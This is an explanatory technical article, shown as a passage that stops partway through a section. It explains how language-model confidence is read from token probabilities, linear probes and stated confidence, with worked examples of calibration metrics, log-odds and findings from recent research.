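# Reading a language model's beliefs from token probabilities, linear probes and stated confidence

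## What are the three ways to read a model's confidence?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use these models to answer questions, write software and forecast events, and they often want to know how sure a model is of what it has written. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is three times as likely as no rain. Researchers now routinely attribute credences to language models, using three main sources: the probabilities the model gives to words, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network, and the figure the model gives when asked how confident it is. We call each source a channel and any number taken from one a reading.

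The channels can disagree about a single question. In a constructed example, a user gives a model the sentence "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper" and asks whether it is true or false. The model answers "True", a word it gave a probability of 0.98. A classifier applied to the model's internal state gives a probability of 0.81 that the sentence is true. The user then asks how sure the model is, and it writes "90%". The sentence is true, so all three numbers favor the right answer, but they imply error rates of one in fifty, roughly one in five, and one in ten.

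### Where the numbers come from

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The path from text to probability runs as follows in the account of Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the other tokens. After the last layer it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, positive or negative, called a logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

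p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the logits, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose that in the Danube example "True" has a logit of 6.0, "False" has 2.1, and the other tokens add almost nothing to the sum. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "True" is 0.98. Changing only the temperature gives 0.88 at 2 and 0.9996 at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice for reading the probabilities.

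The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. For example, fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which does not fall merely because an answer is long. They also found that this score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the same answers had a mean score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Another method is to sample many answers and count how often each one appears. If a model names David Fincher as the director of a film in 40 of 100 attempts, its estimated confidence in Fincher is about 0.4. This method estimates the model's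 output probabilities without reading them directly, so it belongs with the token channel.

A linear probe takes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. It multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer contributes. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects sentences known to be true or false, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits the weights, leaving the model unchanged.

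The researcher also chooses the label a probe is trained to predict, so two probes that both look like measures of confidence may have learned to predict different things. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another.

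Stated confidence needs no access to the network. Kim and Kang prompted the model to give its best guess and a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for how likely that guess is to be right. Other prompts have the model choose a phrase. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees its own earlier answer and picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Stated confidence is generated text, so with sampling on, the same question can produce 90% one time and 95% the next.

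At least one experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. After controlling for the probabilities of the answer's tokens, activations at the line break just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance in stated confidence.

### Log-odds

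Many of the interesting probabilities are near 0 or 1, where they are awkward to compare. Log-odds make the comparison easier. If a proposition has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds, for : against | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 : 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 : 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 : 1 | 6.91 |
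| 0.000001 (one in a million) | 1 : 999,999 | −13.82 |

The table omits probabilities of 0 and 1 because they lie at minus infinity and plus infinity on the scale.

Distance on the log-odds scale measures evidence. An observation twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds wherever one starts. Ten such observations, independent of each other, raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.999. Another ten add just as much to the log-odds but raise the probability only to 0.999999. At the low end, Yudkowsky (2016) notes in *Bayes' rule* that 1% and one in a million are about as far apart in probability as 11% and 10%. In log-odds, the first gap is 9.2 and the second is 0.11.

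The same step in probability can therefore represent very different amounts of evidence. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.989 to 0.999 adds 2.4, sixty times as much. Suppose a channel exaggerates by a fifth, multiplying every log-odds by 1.2 (a simple case of the straight-line distortion that a conversion map can undo). A credence of 0.6 becomes 0.62, a change nobody would notice, but a credence of 0.999 becomes 0.99975, which makes a 1 in 1,000 risk of error look like 1 in 4,000.

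The log-odds scale also shows that a set of phrases can hide large differences in confidence. "Better than even", at 0.5 to 0.6, spans 0.4 units of log-odds. "Almost certain" begins at 2.2 and has no upper limit, so a model that picks it may have a confidence of 0.91 or 0.999999.

The token channel also gives log-odds directly. When only two tokens matter, the log-odds of one against the other are the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature. In the Danube example, that is 6.0 − 2.1 = 3.9 at a temperature of 1, and changing the temperature only rescales it.

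### Calibration and discrimination

Readings are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true. For example, 70% of the claims with a reading of 70% should be true. Discrimination is how well the readings rank true claims above false ones, regardless of their scale.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the readings into bins, often ten of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average reading and the share of claims that were true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of readings in each bin, and a perfect score is zero. With ten bins, all readings between 0.9 and 1 go into one bin, so ECE measures calibration only coarsely for the readings where log-odds differ most.

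The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so any rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change it.

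Two measures of confidence can rank forecasts equally well but differ in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model of 8 billion parameters trained to forecast news events. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. A probe on its activations had less than half the expected calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). The probe and the stated figures ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so they differed almost entirely in scale.

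Two further measures, the Brier score and the log score, reward both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reading and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The log score is the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best score on average only by reporting exactly what it believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look, in 1950, for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

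Forecasters minimize their expected Brier penalty by reporting their true credence. Someone with credence q who reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. Accuracy gives no such incentive because it depends only on which side of one half a reading falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) draws this contrast.

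The Brier score and the log score behave very differently near certainty. If a claim read at 0.999 turns out to be false, the Brier penalty is 0.998 and the log penalty is 6.9. At 0.999999, the Brier penalty is almost the same, but the log penalty doubles to 13.8. At exactly 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite.

The Brier score also splits into parts, a result from 1973 that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out as:

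Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each reading and the frequency of true claims at that reading, so despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the base rate, the share of true claims overall. It is large when the frequency of true claims varies a lot between readings. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that other strictly proper scores, including the log score, split the same way.

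For example, two forecasters might judge ten claims, seven of which are true. The first gives every claim a probability of 0.7, the base rate. The second gives 0.9 to six claims, all of them true, and 0.2 to the other four, one of which is true.

| Measure | Always 0.7 | Uses 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.007 |
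| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.135 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which of the ten claims to check. The other forecaster has a worse ECE, but it narrows the search for the three false claims to four candidates.

Something similar happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among sampled answers on the 842 test questions for which they had all three readings. The answers came from Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and 28% of them were correct. After calibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE (0.037, against 0.050 for probes and 0.070 for agreement), so choosing by ECE alone would have selected it, even though it was the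 least informative of the three. It had the worst Brier score (0.171, against 0.152 for probes and 0.147 for agreement) because its readings clustered near the base rate and its resolution was half that of agreement. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.28 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.20.

Poor reliability can outweigh good resolution, though. Siegert describes an artificial forecaster facing events whose true probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55. It reports every probability exactly, except that it says 1 whenever the truth is 0.55. That error adds a reliability penalty of 0.034, which is more than the 0.029 the forecaster gains from resolution, so it scores worse than someone who always says 0.3. Under the log score, its expected penalty would be infinite.

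### What a reading might be a reading of

All of these measures compare readings with outcomes. Whether that is the right comparison depends on what the reading should estimate. It could be the model's credence, the chance that its answer is correct, or the true probability of an event, and these three are easy to confuse.

A coin example from *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* illustrates the difference between credence and true probability. If you suspect that a coin is biased but have no idea which way, your credence in heads should be 0.5, even though the coin may land heads 80% or 20% of the time. You could learn the bias by tossing the coin a thousand times, but 0.5 would still have been the right credence before the first toss.

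The true probability is not much use for settled facts. The Danube is longer than the Dnieper, so the probability of that is 1. The chance that the model's answer is correct has to be a frequency over some set of similar questions. If the model gets 85 of 100 river comparisons right, then 0.85 is a fair figure for this one, though a different set of questions could give a different figure. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on both the readings and the population of questions, and that readings calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly off on a part of it. The model's credence in the Danube claim could still be 0.98 or 0.6, or it may not exist.

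Outcomes can directly test a reading that estimates the chance of a correct answer or the true probability of an event. The test compares the readings with how often the answers were correct or the events happened across many cases, although for one-off events it checks probabilities only in groups. Outcomes test a reading of the model's credence only indirectly, and the test can reject accurate readings and accept inaccurate ones. For example, a model might hold a popular misconception with a credence of 0.95. An accurate reading of that credence would look badly calibrated, and a conversion map fitted to outcomes would improve the reading's score while moving it away from the credence. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

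Lin and colleagues thought imitation was unlikely to explain their results. They had trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. Its strengths and weaknesses on these problems were so unlike a person's that copying human confidence would not have worked. The argument is reasonable for that case, and it shows how outcomes can provide evidence about credences by ruling out other explanations one at a time. Keeling and Street are more doubtful. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they add that even if credences exist, the usual methods may not measure them accurately.

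Another indirect test, which needs no belief about who is imitating whom, checks whether a model's credences obey the rules of probability, as coherent credences must. A model has to get the second step right to answer a two-step question correctly, so its confidence in the whole answer should never exceed its confidence in the second step once it has been told the answer to the first. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, estimating its confidence from agreement among 16 sampled answers, and found that these estimates broke the rule on 31% of questions. Either the model's credences are incoherent or sampled answers do not reveal them, and we can't tell which from the violations alone.

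## What does a token probability measure?

A token probability measures how likely a particular word is to come next, given the text before it. In the Danube example, 0.98 was the probability that the model's reply would begin with "True". That number is evidence about the lengths of the two rivers only because true answers tend to follow such questions in the training text, and because developers then train chat models further to answer correctly. If the same question appeared in a story about a pupil who fails every geography test, a good predictor of text should favor "False", whatever it has learned about rivers.

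Some requests have no true answer. If a user asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the ideal model gives each number a probability of 0.1, and those probabilities don't express doubt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that models often miss the distribution a prompt asks for, and that fine-tuning on mathematical examples brought 12 models closer to it. In that paper, "calibration" means matching the requested distribution, rather than being right 70% of the time on answers given a probability of 70%.

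### Forecasting what people write

Even as a forecast of text, a token probability depends on whose text it forecasts. Psychologists measure a word's predictability by its cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when shown an unfinished sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares cloze probabilities with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of open models, in versions with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison uses 3,085 English sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 human responses.

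The best-fitting model, with 2.8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.49 with the human shares. It assigned a probability of about 0.25 to words that about 75% of people chose. Its probabilities were about right on average for words that hardly anyone or everyone chose, so the shortfall was in the middle of the range. Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people had given did not remove the shortfall. The scoring method doesn't explain it either. Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first word-piece of each human response, which would, if anything, raise the model's probabilities, since several words can share a first piece.

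They call this miscalibration, which is right if the standard is people's guesses. But Pythia learned from a large mixed collection of documents, in which a sentence can continue in ways that a volunteer in an experiment would not think of. A probability of 0.25 could therefore be about right for the documents even if it is too low for the volunteers. Larger Pythia models also matched people better than smaller ones, so there is no reason to expect a current chat model to differ from people by the same factor of three.

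### From words to answers

To score a whole answer, one multiplies. If the answer a consists of tokens t_1 to t_n and follows a context c, its probability is

P(a | c) = p(t_1 | c) × p(t_2 | c, t_1) × … × p(t_n | c, t_1, …, t_(n−1))

This is exactly how often the model would write that string if one sampled from it at a temperature of 1. The length-normalized score, the geometric mean mentioned earlier, is the nth root of this product:

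S(a | c) = P(a | c)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) × Σ ln p(t_i | c, t_1, …, t_(i−1))]

The length-normalized score is not a probability, unlike the product of the token probabilities. Suppose a user asks who the first US president was. The model starts its reply with "Washington" with probability 0.35 and with "George" with probability 0.60, and after "George" it writes "Washington" with probability 0.95. The answers "Washington" and "George Washington" therefore have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.57. Their length-normalized scores are 0.35 and 0.75, which add up to 1.1. Probabilities could not add up to more than 1 here, because the model can give only one of the two answers.

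The example has another problem. Both strings name the same man, so the probability that the model names Washington is 0.92, and neither string shows it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the difficulty by listing the possible answers with letters, so that the model replies with a single token such as "B". For free text, the remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning:

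P(meaning k | c) = Σ P(a | c), over every answer a that means k

Nobody can list every such string, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, reduced each answer to a short standard form, often using another language model, and counted how often each form appeared.

Lettered options add a difficulty, because some probability goes to tokens that are not options. Suppose the letter A gets 0.30, the other three letters get 0.10 between them, and the remaining 0.60 goes to openings such as "The" or "Let". The raw probability of A is 0.30, but normalizing it, by dividing by the total for the four letters, gives 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both versions for five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks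 with five prompts each. The choice of version changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. For one Mistral model classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones. Some of the average effect came from an inconsistency in how their software identified the model's answer, but 0.114 remained once they used a single rule.

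Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalized version, which is the sensible default for comparing models. However, normalizing hides the total probability the options received. A model that gives the four letters a total of 0.001, with three quarters of that on A, also gets a normalized reading of 0.75 for A, so the total is worth reporting too.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a way to ask about truth more directly. The model first proposes an answer. The researcher then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of one token:

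P(True) = p("True" | question, proposed answer, "Is the proposed answer true or false?")

Because the replies are single words, the length of the proposed answer no longer lowers the score, and its paraphrases no longer take probability away from it. The model is now asked whether the answer is correct, whereas the earlier scores depended on how it was worded. In tests on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, with models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgments.

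P(True) is still the probability of a word in a conversation, and it responds to features of the conversation that have no bearing on truth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this by presenting each option in multiple-choice questions to chat models as either the user's answer or the model's own. Across six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, P(True) for the same answer was 0.158 higher on average when it appeared in the model's turn. Calibration was also worse in the model's turn, with expected calibration error 0.098 higher.

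### What training does to the scale

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on a wide range of lettered multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size. Versions they had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes replies that people prefer more likely, looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature corrected much of this on several tests. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), OpenAI described a similar loss of calibration in 2023.

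Nakkiran and colleagues later explained why a model trained only to predict text should be calibrated. Its training loss is the log score, which rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the top answer on those questions. Training should already have found such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left. They assume that training finds these improvements, and have proved weaker versions of that assumption. They also expect calibration only where the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

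The argument applies to answers as they occur in text. When the training text repeats a popular mistake, a model gets a better log score by giving that mistake a high probability.

Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for always giving the answer it considers most likely. A model might have a credence of 0.6 that the answer is A and 0.4 that it is B, and receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it writes A with probability a, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), or 0.4 + 0.2a. This is highest at a = 1, so training pushes the probability of "A" toward 1 while the credence stays at 0.6. The token probability then mostly indicates which answer the model has settled on. Actual training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect.

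The evidence fits this account. In more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models (those trained only to predict text), including those below a billion parameters, were well calibrated over meanings when they answered directly. Many of the chat versions were overconfident. The researchers also compared three models from one lineage based on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on example replies, which uses the same log score as pretraining, did little harm to calibration. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies left the model badly miscalibrated.

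Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format by running the tuned models both with and without it. These are their expected calibration errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
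| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training accounts for most of the damage, even though it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. In each family, the damage was greater in the smaller model. These models are all much smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the table doesn't show whether the trend holds at that size.

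Those strongest models also usually reason at length before they answer, and written reasoning separately weakens the link between token probabilities and accuracy. On mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned first. The most common sampled answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. Reading the probability of the final answer's tokens after the reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because that probability mostly measures how well the answer fits the preceding reasoning.

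The damage is not inevitable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so make guessing the better policy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as a reward and improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without losing accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for correct samples that agree with the other samples for the same question and for incorrect samples that disagree with them.

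If post-training multiplied every log-odds by the same constant, a single change of temperature would undo it. Temperature adjustment worked in 2022 on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, which suggests that post-training does roughly this for such questions. But *Mapping from Meaning* found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's phrasing than the base version, and changing the temperature can't remove that added sensitivity.

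### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang show that wording can have a large effect. They tested five chat models, two from Qwen, two from Mistral and one Llama, on four sets of questions: trivia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and four MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions. They prompted each model for a short guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and computed the length-normalized score of the same guess after different preceding texts.

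| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the model's | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Request for a short answer only, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Asking for a short answer changed the score much more than moving "Answer:" from one turn to the other, which had little effect. This is probably because chat models tend to reply to a plain question in full sentences, which makes a bare "Paris" an improbable start even when the model has high confidence in the city. The score after a plain question therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the style of the reply.

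The difference in AUROC matters more than the difference in the mean. Applying one increasing function to every score could in principle raise the mean from 0.149 to 0.732, but it would keep the scores in the same order, which would leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so some pairs of answers must have switched order. For instance, a right answer might score 0.10 and a wrong one 0.12 after the plain question, but 0.85 and 0.60 after the original prompt. Changing the temperature could not cause this switch, because it also preserves order.

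Kim and Kang checked this by fitting the best order-preserving correction separately in each context. The Brier score was still 0.196 after the plain question, compared with 0.170 after the original prompt. In every combination, a conversion map fitted in one context also did worse in the other.

The expected calibration error, by contrast, hardly changed. It was 0.309 after the plain question and 0.308 after the original prompt, although the errors were mostly in opposite directions. The mean score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

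Context can also change whether token scores or stated confidence looks better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, well above that of token scores taken after the plain question but below that of token scores taken after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context changed which measure had the higher AUROC, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero in both contexts. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large. Base models showed smaller shifts with no consistent direction, although several often ignored the requested format, so many of their answers were excluded. With lettered options, the shift nearly vanished for four of the five models, as one would expect if much of the problem lies in how a free-text answer begins.

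Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and that the right one depends on the use. A system that decides whether to give its own answer should read the score under the prompt that produced that answer. They ask researchers who compare token scores with stated confidence to report the following:

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | Its text, and how the model picked tokens |
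| Scored answer | That the score and the grade both belong to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | All text before the answer, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts |
| Combining tokens | The formula, such as the length-normalized score |
| Grading | The rule for a correct answer, and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE |
| ECE estimator | The method and its bins |
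| Uncertainty | Paired intervals, naming a winner only where they exclude zero |
| Supplied answers | Source and exact wording, if the model rates an answer given to it |

Changing the context had the largest effect on the gap in calibration error between the two channels, moving it by 0.287 on average. Stricter grading moved it by up to 0.181, changing the method of combining tokens moved it by about 0.06, and changing the ECE estimator moved it by less than 0.03.

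### From phrases to states of the world

If token probabilities describe words, one can treat them as instrument readings that need calibrating before one can infer anything about the world from them. Dixon (2026) develops this approach in detail in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. The target is a posterior, the probability of each possible state of affairs given the evidence. Dixon defines it without reference to the language model and claims no access to the model's "true belief".

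Dixon's running example is a patient who may need urgent attention. After one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording with the same information, the figures are 0.20 and 0.40. The likeliest phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their total is 0.60 both times. The method goes from phrases to a posterior in four steps:

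1. Fix the states and the phrases that express each one before looking at any test results.
2. Multiply token probabilities to get the probability of each phrase, and add up the phrases for each state. In the example, urgent gets 0.60, routine 0.25 and "insufficient information" 0.10. The remaining 0.05 goes to other phrases.
3. Divide by the total for the declared states, 0.95, which gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Keep the leftover 0.05 on record.
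4. Apply a conversion map fitted on cases with known posteriors. It might turn these figures into 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

The leftover probability matters because the division in the third step magnifies errors. Suppose errors in sorting and scoring the phrases total 0.03. Dixon proves that if the declared states cover 80% of the probability, the resulting state probabilities can be off by at most 0.075 in total. At 20% coverage, the bound is 0.30.

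To test the method, Dixon built artificial cases in which the correct posterior over three states follows exactly from the setup. Two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 each judged 520 cases, with 100 held back for the final test. On those 100, the average Jensen–Shannon error, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match, was 0.037 for one model and 0.039 for the other. Error margins designed to cover 90% of new cases covered 90% and 94%. But the models had to reply with one of three codes, so the experiment tests the conversion map and provides little evidence about the grouping of synonyms.

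Converting the word probabilities raised the correlation between their spread and the spread of the correct posterior from −0.001 to 0.74. Before the conversion, a model that divided its probability among the codes was no more likely to be facing an uncertain case than one that put nearly all of it on a single code.

Dixon also compared phrase probabilities with the confidence the same model printed when asked. The model had to classify 200 short market commentaries as showing appetite for risk, aversion to risk, a mixture, or too little information to tell. Classifications based on phrase probabilities were correct 88.5% of the time and those based on printed probabilities 81.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1 to 13 percentage points. Phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score, by 0.144. The correct classes came from a manual audit of the commentaries, so the comparison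 shows agreement with a careful reader on one kind of text. Kim and Kang's results are a reason not to generalize from it, since a different prompt might have changed which method did better.

Even the converted probabilities depended somewhat on how the case was presented. In a small test with 24 cases, the estimate stayed within a preset margin under simple paraphrases 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. When Dixon moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing any facts, those rates fell to 71% and 81%.

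## What does a linear probe's output measure?

Unlike a token probability, a linear probe's output predicts a label rather than a word. In the Danube example, the probe's output of 0.81 means that an estimated 81% of training sentences with similar activations were labeled "true". This estimate depends on the model's activations and on the researcher's choice of labels, mix of training sentences and fitting method.

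### From activations to a probability

In symbols, for a layer with activations h_1 to h_m, the probe's weighted sum z and its output p are:

z = w_1 h_1 + … + w_m h_m + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function turns log-odds into probabilities, so z is the reading on the log-odds scale. To find the weights, the researcher usually minimizes the log score over N labeled cases, with y_i equal to 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one:

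L = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to the constant and each weight is zero. For the constant, this means Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0, so the average output on the training cases equals the share of positive labels. For the weights, it means the errors are uncorrelated with every activation. If the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the activations, with enough data each output approaches the frequency of positive labels among cases with those activations. Otherwise, the outputs can be right on average but too high or too low in parts of the range.

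A linear probe's output estimates the probability of whatever label the probe was trained to predict, and nothing in the procedure refers to belief. If a researcher labeled sentences by whether they came from an encyclopedia, the output would still be a number between 0 and 1, but it would estimate the chance that a sentence came from an encyclopedia.

### What sets the scale

The outputs' distance from 0.5 depends first on how well the activations separate true sentences from false ones. In a simplified case, a single number x summarizes each sentence. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at g/2 for true sentences and −g/2 for false ones, so g is the gap between the two centers. With equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of g × x that a sentence is true. A true sentence in the middle of its group, at x = g/2, therefore has log-odds of g²/2.

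| Gap between the groups | AUROC | Output for a typical true sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |

All of these outputs are well calibrated. But two layers of one model can have different gaps, so probes at those layers can output 0.88 and 0.989 for the same sentence in a single forward pass. If the model has a single credence in the sentence, at least one of these outputs differs from it.

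The scale breaks down when the training data are perfectly separable. Suppose some choice of weights and constant gives every true training sentence a positive z and every false one a negative z. Each doubling of the weights and constant also doubles every z, which moves every output closer to its label and lowers L. L therefore has no minimum, and the outputs approach 0 and 1 as the weights grow.

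Perfect separation is also easy to get by accident. Barring coincidences, a probe with m weights and a constant can separate any m + 1 training cases, whatever their labels. Models of around 8 billion parameters typically have about 4,000 activations per token at each layer, so a researcher who labeled 2,000 sentences by tossing a coin could fit a probe whose outputs on those sentences approached 0 and 1, even if the model had a credence of 0.6 in every sentence. Testing on new sentences would reveal the problem, because the probe's AUROC would be near 0.5. Sarfati and colleagues found this when they trained probes on random labels as a control. But a probe trained on real labels can have a high AUROC on new sentences and still have outputs that are far too extreme, since AUROC doesn't depend on their scale.

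Researchers prevent runaway weights with regularization, usually a penalty on large weights, or by stopping training early. For example, a probe might be trained on just two sentences, a true one at x = 1 and a false one at x = −1. If the researcher adds a penalty of (λ/2) × w² to the average log score, the best weight satisfies 1/(1 + e^w) = λw.

| Penalty λ | Fitted weight | Output for the true sentence | Output for the false sentence |
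|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | no limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

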